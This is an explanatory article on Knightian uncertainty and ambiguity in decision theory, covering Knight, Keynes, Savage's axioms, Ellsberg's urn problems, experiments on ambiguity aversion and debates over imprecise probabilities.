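# Knightian uncertainty and decision-making without a single probability

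## What separates risk from Knightian uncertainty?

A person faces Knightian uncertainty when they have to choose but the evidence does not determine the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Under risk, the probabilities are given or measurable. A roulette player knows the chance of each number, and an insurer can count how many houses burn in a year. Nobody has such figures for the outbreak of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years, two examples that the British economist John Maynard Keynes gave in 1937. Knightian uncertainty is named after Frank Knight, an American economist who drew the distinction in 1921. Much of the later literature prefers the word "ambiguity", which Daniel Ellsberg introduced in 1961 (Machina and Siniscalchi, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, 2013).

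The distinction is controversial because the standard theory of rational choice has no obvious place for it. That theory is expected utility.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of states, acts and outcomes. A state is one way the world may be, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. The agent ranks the acts. For example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red, 20 black and 40 yellow. Someone will draw one ball at random, so there are three states, one for each colour. The agent may bet on a colour or take $30 instead.

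| Act | Red (30 balls) | Black (20 balls) | Yellow (40 balls) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 0.33 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0.22 |
| Bet on yellow | $0 | $0 | $100 | 0.44 |
| Take the $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 | 0.40 |

Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the agent. Here $0 has utility 0, $100 has utility 1, and $30 has utility 0.4. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. The bet on red has an expected utility of (1/3 × 1) + (2/9 × 0) + (4/9 × 0), or about 0.33. This is less than 0.4, so the agent prefers the $30, although the bet pays $33.33 on average. This preference is ordinary risk aversion and involves no doubt about the odds.

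Now suppose the agent doesn't know how many of the other 60 balls are black and how many are yellow. The bet on red is still worth 0.33 and the $30 is still worth 0.40. But the evidence allows the probability of black to be anything from 0 to 2/3, and so could the expected utility of the bet on black, which means the agent doesn't have the single number that the recipe requires.

### Knight's theory of profit

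Knight came to the distinction by asking why firms make profits and losses. In the theory of perfect competition, rivals bid the price of a good down to its cost, so no profit remains. Some economists had explained the profits and losses of real firms as the result of bearing risk. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, disagreed, using champagne as an example. Some bottles burst, but a producer loses a nearly constant share of them, so he counts the loss as a cost, like wages, and the customer pays for it. The owner of a single house cannot average out fires in this way, but an insurance company that covers thousands of houses can, and its premium turns the owner's risk of fire into a fixed cost. Under perfect competition, prices cover these costs like any others, so bearing measurable risk earns no profit.

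In Knight's theory, profit depends on errors that cannot be averaged out over many cases. An entrepreneur pays for labour and other services at rates agreed in advance, and later sells the product at a price he had to guess. Knight sorted the probabilities behind such guesses by how a person arrives at them. The odds for a perfect die can be calculated, and the odds of a fire can be found by tabulating past cases. Neither method works for what Knight called "estimates". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer cannot calculate the chance that his judgement is wrong, and there are too few similar decisions to find it by counting. Knight used "risk" for cases like dice and fires, and "uncertainty" for cases like the factory. He thought the boundary was a matter of degree, since no two houses are exactly alike and hardly any business decision is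 wholly without precedent.

Knight's distinction is less like the modern contrast between known and unknown probabilities than it first appears, because he insisted that people in the manufacturer's position do form a judgement of probability. When only a single case is at stake, he saw "no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty, since the person expresses his estimate as so many successes in so many trials and feels towards it as he would towards any other odds. Knight added reservations, chiefly that a person's judgements over a lifetime partly average out, so that few cases are really single. He also imagined a man who knows that an urn contains red and black balls but not how many of each. Knight held that this man, if he must bet, has to act as though the chances were equal, even if the true ratio is three to one.

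Knight also noticed that a manufacturer estimates an outcome and then estimates how far to trust that estimate, and that his action depends as much on the trust as on the estimate. Ellsberg later built his notion of ambiguity around the same feeling of confidence. But when the manufacturer's opinion is itself an estimate of a probability, Knight treated the uncertainty he feels as that probability multiplied by his degree of trust in it, which gives a single number.

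LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, concluded that economists had misread Knight. They argued that he assumed people always act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that he used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse. These markets can collapse because of moral hazard, where insured people take less care, or adverse selection, where the people with the most reason to expect a loss are the ones who buy insurance. Machina and Siniscalchi find the argument about subjective probabilities convincing.

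LeRoy and Singell's claim about insurance is more doubtful. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, object that it reads 1980s economics into a 1921 book. In the textbook market for used cars, sellers know more than buyers about which cars are lemons, yet everyone agrees on what a lemon is. Knight's uncertainty, they argue, arises when nobody can even list the possible outcomes. Their objection has merit, since Knight defines uncertainty by the uniqueness of the situation, not by the behavior of careless or secretive policyholders. Their own proposal fits less well with his main example, in which a manufacturer knows what a successful extension of his factory would look like but has no set of similar extensions to count. Their strongest support is a passage in which Knight makes knowledge of all the alternative possibilities a condition of profitless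 competition.

The two papers disagree on that point, but both accept that Knight's businessman has a probability in his head. The modern sense of "Knightian uncertainty", in which an agent may have no single probability, goes further than Knight did.

### Keynes: probabilities without numbers

Keynes proposed the more radical idea in his theory of probability, published in the same year as Knight's book. For Keynes, a probability is a logical relation between a body of evidence and a proposition, and it gives the degree of belief that the evidence makes rational. He thought this no more depended on personal taste than a theorem of geometry does.

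Keynes held that probabilities seldom have numerical values, except mainly where the evidence supports a division into equally likely cases, as with dice. Elsewhere one can sometimes say that one proposition is more probable than another but not by how much, and sometimes one cannot say even that. Keynes asked whether, on setting out for a walk, we always expect rain as more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not, and he was "prepared to argue that on some of these occasions none of these alternatives hold". In modern terms, his probabilities form a partial order. If A is at least as probable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as probable as C, but some pairs cannot be compared. Machina and Siniscalchi call this the earliest formal statement of beliefs that are not probabilities in the usual sense.

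The principle of insufficient reason fills the gaps by treating possibilities as equally likely whenever there is no reason to favour one of them, but it can give incompatible answers from the same information. This was one of Keynes's several objections to it. Suppose we know only that a one-pound weight has a volume between 1 and 3 cubic inches. If all volumes in that range are equally likely, there is an even chance that the volume exceeds 2 cubic inches, which means a density below 1/2 pound per cubic inch. But the same information puts the density between 1/3 and 1, and if all densities in that range are equally likely, there is an even chance that the density is below 2/3.

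He raised a subtler difficulty about an urn with 100 balls, each black or red. One could assume that every number of black balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely, or that each ball is independently as likely to be black as red. Both assumptions give a one-half chance of drawing black on a single draw. But if a ball is drawn, put back, and a second ball drawn, the chance that the colours match is about 67 per cent on the first assumption and about 50 per cent on the second. Knight's bettor, who acts as though the chances were equal, has therefore not yet settled what he believes about the urn.

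### Ramsey and Savage: probabilities from choices

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, doubted that Keynes's logical relations existed. In 1926 he proposed measuring the strength of a belief by how far someone is willing to act on it, and the simplest such action is a bet (summarised in Gilboa and Marinacci, *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, 2011).

Betting odds alone are a crude instrument, because an extra dollar may mean more to a poor person than to a rich one. Ramsey therefore measured utility before belief. He began with a proposition P whose truth the agent does not care about for its own sake, and on which she would as soon bet one way as the other; her degree of belief in P is one half. If she is indifferent between "a if P is true, d if not" and "b if P is true, c if not", then the utilities satisfy a + d = b + c, and enough comparisons of this kind yield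 a scale. Belief in any other proposition R then follows. Find a sure outcome of utility a that she finds exactly as good as a prospect with utility b if R is true and c if it is false. Since a = pb + (1 − p)c, her degree of belief in R is

p = (a − c) / (b − c).

For the urn with the uncounted balls, this method gives an agent who finds $30 exactly as good as the bet on yellow a degree of belief in yellow of (0.4 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.4, whether or not anyone has ever looked inside. One could also offer Keynes's walker bets on rain and calculate her degree of belief in the same way.

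Ramsey also argued that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at both ideas independently. But Ramsey assumed that people maximise expected utility, which a follower of Keynes need not accept.

The American statistician Leonard Savage removed the assumption in 1954. He began with nothing except an agent's ranking of acts, and imposed conditions on the ranking:

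- Of any two acts, the agent holds at least one to be as good as the other, and her ranking is transitive.
- Replacing an outcome with a better one, on an event that matters to her, improves the act.
- If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the prize.
- She is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- She can divide the states so finely that a change of outcome on any one piece never overturns a strict preference.
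- Her ranking obeys the sure-thing principle, which is set out below.

Savage proved that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there are a utility function u and a single probability measure P such that the agent ranks acts by their expected utility. This model is called subjective expected utility. The agent need not calculate anything, but she chooses as if she did. Gilboa and Marinacci explain how the proof runs. If she prefers a bet on one event to the same bet on another, we take her to consider the first event more likely. Because the states divide so finely, only one probability measure fits all these comparisons. Each act then becomes a lottery with known odds, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's older theory of choice under risk supplies the utilities.

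Under the sure-thing principle, the ranking of two acts does not depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. Write "f on E, h elsewhere" for the act that pays what f pays if the event E occurs and what h pays if it does not. Then for all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event E:

(f on E, h elsewhere) is at least as good as (g on E, h elsewhere)
if and only if
(f on E, h′ elsewhere) is at least as good as (g on E, h′ elsewhere).

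The urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones gives an illustration, with "red or black" as the event E.

| Act | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Change that common $0 to a common $100, and they become the two bets in the lower half of the table. So an agent who prefers red to black must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". The reasoning is attractive: if the ball is yellow, her choice will have made no difference, and if it is not, she faces the same decision in both halves of the table. (Ellsberg chose this urn because he expected many people to rank the bets otherwise.)

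Savage acknowledged in his book that people feel relatively "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others. He complained that neither his theory nor any other method he knew of made this distinction less vague.

### Acts that pay in lotteries

Savage's proof requires states that can be divided indefinitely, so three colours of ball are too few. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter proof in 1963, and many later theories of ambiguity use their setting. In it, an act assigns each state a lottery with known odds, as if the result of a horse race decided which roulette wheel the agent gets to play.

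This makes it possible to mix acts. For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αf + (1 − α)h is the act that yields, in each state, the lottery of f with probability α and the lottery of h with probability 1 − α. The independence axiom is then a close relative of the sure-thing principle, with a coin in the place of the event E:

f is at least as good as g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h is at least as good as αg + (1 − α)h.

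If the coin lands one way, the agent gets h in either case, so only the comparison of f with g should count. As Machina and Siniscalchi explain, Anscombe and Aumann derived the condition from two assumptions. The first is that the agent obeys expected utility when acts are themselves the prizes in a lottery with known odds. The second is that she does not care whether the wheel spins before or after the horse race, so she treats a lottery over acts as a state-by-state mixture of them. If she also never objects to a better lottery in one state, other things equal, she must have a probability for each horse winning.

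Independence is a stronger assumption than it may appear. Suppose that an agent is indifferent between the bet on black and the bet on yellow, and that a fair coin decides which of the two she gets. If the ball is red she gets nothing; if it is black or yellow she has an even chance of $100. Her overall chance of winning is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, however the 60 balls divide between black and yellow. By independence, this mixture is exactly as good as the bet on black alone, whose chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone who thinks the coin makes her better off, because it replaces an unknown chance with a known one, disagrees with the axiom.

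### What is left of the distinction?

If every coherent agent must satisfy Savage's conditions, Knight's manufacturer assigns a probability to his factory's success, just as he does to a roll of a die. The factory's probability may be harder to defend to others, but it enters his decision in the same way. Langlois and Cosgel describe how this view allowed economists to ignore uncertainty altogether, because if probability is a personal assessment, every uncertain situation is a case of risk. Knight's theory of profit could survive, since an insurer still cannot pool one-of-a-kind ventures, but the distinction between risk and uncertainty would no longer describe any difference in how people choose.

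SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, a note from a European forum on money and finance, quotes LeRoy and Singell as saying that to deny subjective probabilities is to deny that agents can choose consistently among lotteries. The note accepts this consequence because rational people do not bet on most things, and it cites both Keynes and Knight in support. Keynes supports the position better. He describes a walker who cannot say whether rain is more likely than not. She may also be unable to rank a bet on rain against a bet on a coin, which would violate Savage's first condition. Gilboa and Marinacci object instead that the axioms may persuade an agent that she ought to have a probability but do not determine which one. Neither reply refutes Savage's theorem, since its conclusion follows from its conditions. If every coherent agent has a probability, and no one can reasonably reject Savage's conditions,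 it is unclear what remains of Knight's distinction beyond an observation about insurance.

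## How do people choose when the odds are unknown?

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described two choice problems in which he expected many people to break Savage's sure-thing principle, some of them without regret. If he was right, these people do not choose as if they assigned a probability to every event, and Knight's distinction describes a real difference in behaviour.

### Ellsberg's urns

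In one problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100. The agent first chooses between betting on red and betting on black, then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Winning balls | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
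| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg expected most people to prefer betting on red to betting on black, but to prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". In both cases they would be choosing a bet with known odds over a comparable bet with unknown odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Someone indifferent in both choices is ambiguity neutral, and someone with the opposite preferences is ambiguity seeking.

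No probabilities fit the choices that Ellsberg expected. Suppose the agent does have a probability for each colour, and write these as p(red), p(black) and p(yellow). Since every bet pays either $100 or nothing, she prefers whichever bet she thinks more likely to win, however much or little she dislikes risk. Then:

1. She prefers red to black, so p(red) > p(black).
2. She prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, so p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow).
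3. Subtracting p(yellow) from both sides of line 2 gives p(black) > p(red), which contradicts line 1.

The argument holds whatever she believes about the contents of the urn, because it does not use the fact that 30 of the balls are red. It does require strict preferences, since a person who is indifferent and picks at random will produce Ellsberg's pattern one time in four.

The same choices violate the sure-thing principle, under which it should not matter whether both bets pay nothing on yellow or both pay $100. It might matter to her because, with yellow added, the bet on black wins on all 60 of the uncounted balls, so she no longer has to care how they divide. Adding yellow to the bet on red makes its odds, which were known, depend on that division. The sure-thing principle does not allow for this consideration, which concerns black and yellow together and cannot be assigned to either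 state alone.

Ellsberg's other problem uses two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People typically do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known contents. If an agent prefers betting on red from the known urn to betting on red from the unknown one, her probability for red in the unknown urn must be below one half. The same reasoning puts her probability for black below one half, but the two probabilities must sum to one because every ball is red or black. Knight's bettor faced the same kind of urn and treated the colours as equally likely.

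### Raiffa's coin

Ellsberg tried his problems on colleagues. According to his summary, which Machina and Siniscalchi reproduce, the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's axioms or said they would. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, and others did so "sadly but persistently". Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, tended to break them, felt guilty and reconsidered.

After further thought, Raiffa gave what is still the standard reply. It compares two gambles, each decided by a fair coin. The first gives the agent the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on black or yellow if it lands tails. The second gives her the bet on black for heads and the bet on red or yellow for tails. If she has Ellsberg's preferences, she likes the first gamble's bet better whichever way the coin lands, so presumably she prefers that gamble. But whatever ball is drawn, exactly one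 of the two bets in each gamble wins. Raiffa wrote that "something must give", because both gambles therefore offer an even chance of $100 and she has no reason to prefer either.

The weak point in Raiffa's argument may be the word "presumably". The step from preferring what each side of the coin offers to preferring the coin toss as a whole is a form of the independence axiom, which a person who dislikes unknown odds has a reason to resist. She can be indifferent between the coin tosses and still prefer red when there is no coin. But she must then sometimes deny that a coin toss between two better options is better than a coin toss between two worse ones. Raiffa's argument also has a practical limit, which K. R. W. Brewer pointed out in 1963. It applies only if the agent can bet on either an event or its complement, so someone who can bet only on black cannot set up the coin toss.

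### Experiments with urns

Ellsberg ran no formal experiments, but others soon did. William Fellner, who had discovered the two-urn problem independently, tested versions of it on Yale undergraduates in 1961 and found that they tended overall to prefer the known odds. Machina and Siniscalchi list later studies of business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives that generally found the same preference. In studies where subjects choose once between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds, 60 to 70 per cent commonly choose the known odds.

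Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson ran a more thorough test in 1979 by varying the number of red balls. With no red balls in the urn, everyone should choose black over red and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". With only red balls, everyone should make the opposite choices. As the share of red rises, an agent who obeys the sure-thing principle switches at the same share in both choices. An ambiguity-averse agent switches from black to red earlier than from "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", and between the two switches she shows Ellsberg's pattern. MacCrimmon and Larsson used 100-ball urns with seven shares of red between 0.20 and 0.50. They found such an interval, and violations of the principle were most common when the share was 0.33.

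Other experiments show that ambiguity aversion depends heavily on how the experimenter poses the question. If people value a bet less because its odds are unknown, they should also offer less money for it when they see it alone. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky tested this in 1995 by having subjects price each bet separately instead of choosing between them. Machina and Siniscalchi report that ambiguity aversion shrank substantially but did not disappear, and that two other teams obtained the same result. Much of people's dislike of the unknown urn seems to come from seeing it next to a known one. This is hard to explain with any theory that values each act independently of the alternatives, including most of the theories that economists built to explain Ellsberg's choices.

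Yoram Halevy's 2007 experiment suggests that ambiguity aversion is partly related to how people handle complicated odds. He added two urns to Ellsberg's two. In one, a random draw fixed the number of black balls, with every number equally likely. In the other, the balls were either all black or all red, with an even chance of each. A bet on black from either added urn has an overall one-half chance of winning. A person who treats such a two-step gamble like a one-step gamble with the same overall odds "reduces compound lotteries". Halevy had subjects value bets on all four urns, for prizes of $2 and $20, and found that those who reduced compound lotteries were typically ambiguity neutral.

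The correlation may be evidence that the effect comes from confusion about the arithmetic, but it does not establish this. A person might understand the arithmetic and still dislike any gamble in which the contents of the urn are in doubt, even when told the odds of each composition. Halevy concluded that no single model describes all his subjects.

### Small chances and losses

People can also prefer unknown odds to known ones. Ellsberg suspected this and described a case in his doctoral thesis. One urn holds 10 balls of each of ten colours. Another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions of the same colours, some of which may be missing. A bet on red from the known urn has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Ellsberg thought a significant number of people would rather bet on red from the unknown urn, where the chance might be much higher. If red were instead the only losing colour, he expected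 most people to prefer the known urn, because the unknown one might contain many red balls.

Experiments on losses show a similar pattern. In 1988 Barbara Kahn and Rakesh Sarin found that subjects tended to avoid ambiguity when a loss was unlikely and to seek it when a loss was very likely. W. Kip Viscusi and Harrell Chesson later found that this switch happened at a loss probability of about one half. When Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther asked professional actuaries to price insurance, the actuaries were also averse to ambiguity about unlikely losses, and less so as the loss became more likely.

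In these cases, people seem to respond to whether the unknown odds have more room to rise or to fall. A 10 per cent chance of winning could be far better than it looks but not much worse. If people were responding only to missing information, which they dislike, they would be averse to ambiguity in all of these cases. Ambiguity aversion is therefore more likely to appear with the standard urns, which offer moderate chances of a gain, and a person who shows it there may not show it elsewhere. Michèle Cohen, Jean-Yves Jaffray and Tanios Said found no correlation between their subjects' ambiguity aversion for gains and for losses.

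### How strong is the effect?

Even for gains, the effect may be weaker than the early studies suggested. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve replaced the urn with decks of red, black and white cards, with white in place of yellow. Like MacCrimmon and Larsson, they varied the share of red cards, but they used each subject's choices to estimate two switching points. These are the share of red at which she is indifferent between red and black, and the share at which she is indifferent between "black or white" and "red or white". Savage's agent has the same switching point for both choices, and it is 1/3 if she also thinks black and white equally likely. A strongly ambiguity-averse agent has a switching point below 1/3 for the first choice and above 1/3 for the second.

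To convince subjects that they were honest, the experimenters counted out the cards for a practice bet in front of them, put the cards through a shuffling machine and had a subject turn up the winning card. They ran one version at Harvard and two at University College London, the first of which had 76 subjects in the laboratory. Across the versions, about a third of the observations had both switching points next to 1/3, compared with the one in sixteen expected from random answers. The principle of insufficient reason predicted choices much better than any other theory they tested. Hardly anyone chose as though the deck were always the least favourable one possible.

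Some ambiguity aversion remained. In the model that best fits the London data, subjects switch at a red share of about 0.31 in both choices but sometimes depart from this at random. They follow their underlying preference 90 per cent of the time when they prefer the known bet and 80 per cent of the time when they prefer the unknown one. A statistical test rejects a version without this bias, in which both figures are 82 per cent, at the 10 per cent level but not at the 5 per cent level.

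Binmore and colleagues think their stricter standard explains part of the difference from earlier work. If they had looked only at the choice between red and black, they would have counted 53, 68 and 73 per cent of observations in the three versions as strongly ambiguity averse. For the other choice, the figures were 65, 46 and 48 per cent. They are right that one choice is often not enough, since someone who prefers red to black may simply believe that black is rare. But some single choices cannot be explained by any probabilities. They cite an experiment by Gideon Keren and Léonie Gerritsen, in which subjects could bet on red from an urn where its chance was 1/3, or on green or on blue from an urn where those two colours together made up slightly more than 2/3 of the balls. A large majority bet on red, even though at least one of green and blue must have a probability above 1/3.

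The method of payment can also hide ambiguity aversion. Many experimenters ask for several choices and pay for one picked at random. A subject can then hedge by betting on black in one round and yellow in another, which, much like Raiffa's coin, removes the unknown odds. Aurélien Baillon, Halevy and Chen Li found in 2022 that random payment roughly halves measured ambiguity aversion in an Ellsberg design. Binmore and colleagues had worried about this and removed the easiest such hedge from the third version of their experiment, but ambiguity aversion stayed slight by their two-choice standard.

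### Fifty budgets per person

Two choices from a subject are too few to show whether she breaks the sure-thing principle in particular or is just inconsistent. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested all the axioms behind subjective expected utility together, using data that David Ahn and others had published in 2014. In that experiment, 154 subjects each divided a budget among three accounts 50 times, at prices that changed each round. Each account paid out in one of three states. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3 and that the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in some unknown way, as black and yellow do in Ellsberg's urn. A subject could eliminate her exposure to ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two accounts with unknown odds. Another 168 subjects faced the same task but knew that each state had a probability of 1/3.

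Only 20 of the 154 subjects made fifty choices that some stable ranking could explain exactly, and none fitted expected utility exactly. Dembo and colleagues therefore measured how close each subject came to a theory by how much her budgets had to be shrunk before her choices agreed with it. A score of 0.9 means that she wasted up to 10 per cent of her budget by the theory's standard. The table gives the percentage of subjects who scored above each of three thresholds.

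| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ranking that respects the known odds and treats the two unknown states alike | 83.1 | 68.2 | 38.3 |
| Expected utility with extra weight on the better or worse unknown state | 70.8 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| Any ranking based on a probability of 1/3 for each state | 66.2 | 44.8 | 22.1 |
| Expected utility with a probability of 1/3 for each state | 53.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |

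The broad class in the top row includes the main models of ambiguity aversion, and it fits many subjects whom expected utility does not. One subject, for example, bought nearly equal amounts of the two unknown accounts in almost every round, whatever their prices. But ambiguity aversion was mild on average. In the model with extra weights, an ambiguity-neutral subject gives the worse unknown state half of the 2/3 probability that the two unknown states share, and a subject who is as averse as possible gives it all of that probability. The best-fitting share was only slightly above one half for the typical subject and below 0.65 for nearly all subjects. This model explained 43 per cent of subjects better than a single probability did, a single probability explained 45 per cent better, and the two tied for the rest.

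The comparison with the risk group is harder to interpret. Expected utility fitted the two groups about equally well, and so did the looser theory that people assign each state a probability of 1/3 but need not maximise expected utility. If ambiguity had a large effect on choices, both theories should fit worse where the odds were unknown. Dembo and colleagues argue that the effect is real because the broad class improves the fit more for their subjects than for simulated ones who make unsystematic errors. This is good evidence that the subjects' departures have a pattern, but weaker evidence that ambiguity causes it, because people also make systematic errors when they know the odds. A more direct control would apply the top row's test to the risk group, with two of its equally likely states standing in for the unknown ones, but Dembo and colleagues treat that test as having no counterpart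 under risk.

### Rigged odds or a considered attitude?

The experiments support a real but modest tendency to avoid unknown odds when the chance of a gain is moderate, with large differences between people. They leave open why people have this tendency. One explanation is that people are applying a habit that is sensible in other situations. Suppose that a stranger, who must pay if you win, offers you the four bets and chooses the mix of black and yellow balls after hearing which bet you want. If you bet on black, he will put in 60 yellow balls and you cannot win. If you bet on red or yellow, he will put in 60 black balls and your chance falls to 1/3. He cannot change the 1/3 chance on red or the 2/3 chance on black or yellow. Ellsberg's choices are therefore the best ones against this stranger, and they contradict no law of probability, because the number of black balls now depends on the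 bet.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that people learn to avoid bets with unknown odds in settings where others can manipulate the odds, and misapply the habit in laboratories where nobody can. They credit the idea to the game theorist Roger Myerson, among others. Some direct evidence supports it. Briony Pulford found significantly more ambiguity aversion after she drew subjects' attention to the possibility of deceit, and Binmore and colleagues, who worked hard to remove suspicion, found little. The second result is only suggestive, since they ran no comparison group with less open procedures.

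But suspicion cannot be the whole explanation. A cheat filling the ten-colour urn would leave out the winning colour, so a suspicious person should avoid a small unknown chance of winning even more strongly than a moderate one. The same applies to a small unknown chance of escaping a loss, yet Kahn and Sarin's subjects tended to seek such chances. The pricing experiments are less decisive. A suspicious subject should offer less for the unknown bet even when she sees it alone, but perhaps only seeing it beside a bet with stated odds makes her wonder why the experimenter withheld the odds.

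Many of the economists who model ambiguity aversion think Ellsberg's choices are a sensible response to poor information. To judge whether they are, Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a test from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who built some of these models. Under this test, a choice is rational for a person if she does not regret it after someone explains the analysis to her without giving her new facts. Many people fail the test when they judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They recognise the error and feel embarrassed, and they make it much less often when they can earn a little money for a right answer or talk it over with others. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect ambiguity-averse people to be embarrassed too, once they see what their preferences imply for decisions made in stages.

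Several of Ellsberg's colleagues understood the axioms thoroughly and still broke them, which is some evidence on the other side. They were few, though, and he reported their reactions informally. Repetition does not seem to change people's minds either, since Binmore and colleagues found no significant difference between early and late rounds. But their subjects could not learn from results, because the experimenters played the real bets only at the end.

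Experiments of this kind can expose mistakes of fact. If a subject avoids black because she thinks the experimenter has tampered with the urn, showing her how he filled it should change her choice. But if she accepts that nobody tampered with the urn, follows the three lines of algebra, and still prefers "red" to "black" and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", she disagrees with the sure-thing principle itself, not with any fact about the experiment. The number of people who choose as she does is no argument for or against the principle.

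## Is it ever reasonable to have no single probability?

Someone who understands the sure-thing principle and still rejects it should be able to explain why. The usual explanation is that she has no probability for drawing a black ball, because nothing she knows about the urn supports one number over another. Bayesians, who hold that a rational person has a single probability for every event, reply that she could always choose a number and gains nothing by refusing.

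### What a probability leaves out

Forty years before Ellsberg, Keynes imagined much the same pair of urns, one with black and white balls in equal numbers and one with an unknown mix. He thought the probability of drawing white was 1/2 for both urns, but that the argument for this figure had more "weight" for the known urn. He used "weight" to mean roughly the amount of relevant evidence, so a new piece of evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

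As another example, suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and another has never been tossed. A person may give each a probability of 1/2 for heads, but nobody could tell from that number alone which coin she knows something about. Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that such a difference in evidence seems to justify preferring to bet on the known urn.

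### Numbers without reasons

Sometimes you have no good reason to choose one probability over another. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a university talk entitled "Cydophines and Abordites". You don't know what the words mean, or even whether they come from chemistry or grammar. You could give "all cydophines are abordites" a probability of one half, since you have no more reason to think it true than false. You could also list four possibilities: all cydophines are abordites, all abordites are cydophines, nothing is both, or neither word tells you anything about the other. If you treat these as equally likely, the probability is one quarter. Gilboa and colleagues see no inconsistency in picking a number here, but they think it is irrational to insist that the number you picked is the probability.

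Nobody has to act on a view about cydophines, so they add cases with more at stake. In one, a health official must decide whether to give newborns a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and she has no good figures for either. She would find it hard to tell bereaved parents that she had made up a probability and followed it.

Savage's conditions don't determine which probability a person should assign, and they permit unreasonable beliefs. Someone could satisfy them while being certain from the start that smoking is harmless, and so remain certain whatever the evidence. Gilboa and colleagues compare the conditions to the moral principle of treating equals equally, which a person can obey by treating everyone badly. They think a rational person wants consistent choices and evidence for her beliefs. When she can't have both, she may do better to give up some consistency.

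A follower of Ramsey or de Finetti could answer that a person is free to believe what she likes when the evidence gives no guidance. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield defend something close to this in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*. They argue that someone with no exact degree of belief can rationally adopt one arbitrarily, but that nobody can rationally abandon an exact one arbitrarily. If they are right, the official may pick a probability, but she was not irrational when she had none.

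Gilboa and colleagues admit that the alternatives are imperfect too. The official could keep to current practice unless she finds a good reason to change it, which looks like a bias towards the status quo, or she could plan for the worst case, which violates the sure-thing principle. Their argument also gives less support to preferring red to black in the 90-ball urn than to preferring the known urn in Ellsberg's two-urn problem. They find the sure-thing principle more compelling when the states it relies on are part of the problem as given. With the 90-ball urn, the relevant event is that the ball is yellow, which the agent can observe. With two urns, it is that a draw from each would give different colours, which she never learns because she bets on only one urn.

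### Length and area

Spreading probability evenly gives different answers under different descriptions, as with Keynes's one-pound weight. If you know only that a square sheet of metal has a side between 0 and 2 metres, an even spread over lengths gives a chance of 1/2 that the side is below 1 metre. An even spread over areas, from 0 to 4 square metres, gives a chance of only 1/4 that the area is below 1 square metre, even though the two conditions describe the same sheets. Climate scientists face the same problem when they model ice in clouds, because they can describe the ice by how fast it falls or by how long it stays up.

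The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports an argument that the philosopher Jake Chandler based on this puzzle. If you suspend judgement about the side, you should also suspend judgement about the area, which the side determines. In each case, you should treat any two ranges of the same width alike. No single probability distribution meets both demands, but the set of all distributions does. Across that set, the probability of any range short of the whole runs from 0 to 1, whether you describe the sheet by its side or its area.

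Someone with that set is consistent and avoids an arbitrary belief, but she has almost no beliefs about the sheet. She gives the same range, 0 to 1, to the side being shorter than 1.99 metres and to its being shorter than 1 centimetre.

Statisticians have long looked for a standard distribution to represent ignorance, but Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, says they still don't agree on one. He accepts the wide range of probabilities as a starting point, though he thinks complete ignorance is rare in practice. He also cites a "false confidence" theorem, which applies to any method that turns data into a smooth probability distribution over an unknown quantity. It shows that for any probability threshold, however high, there are false hypotheses that the method will usually rate above it.

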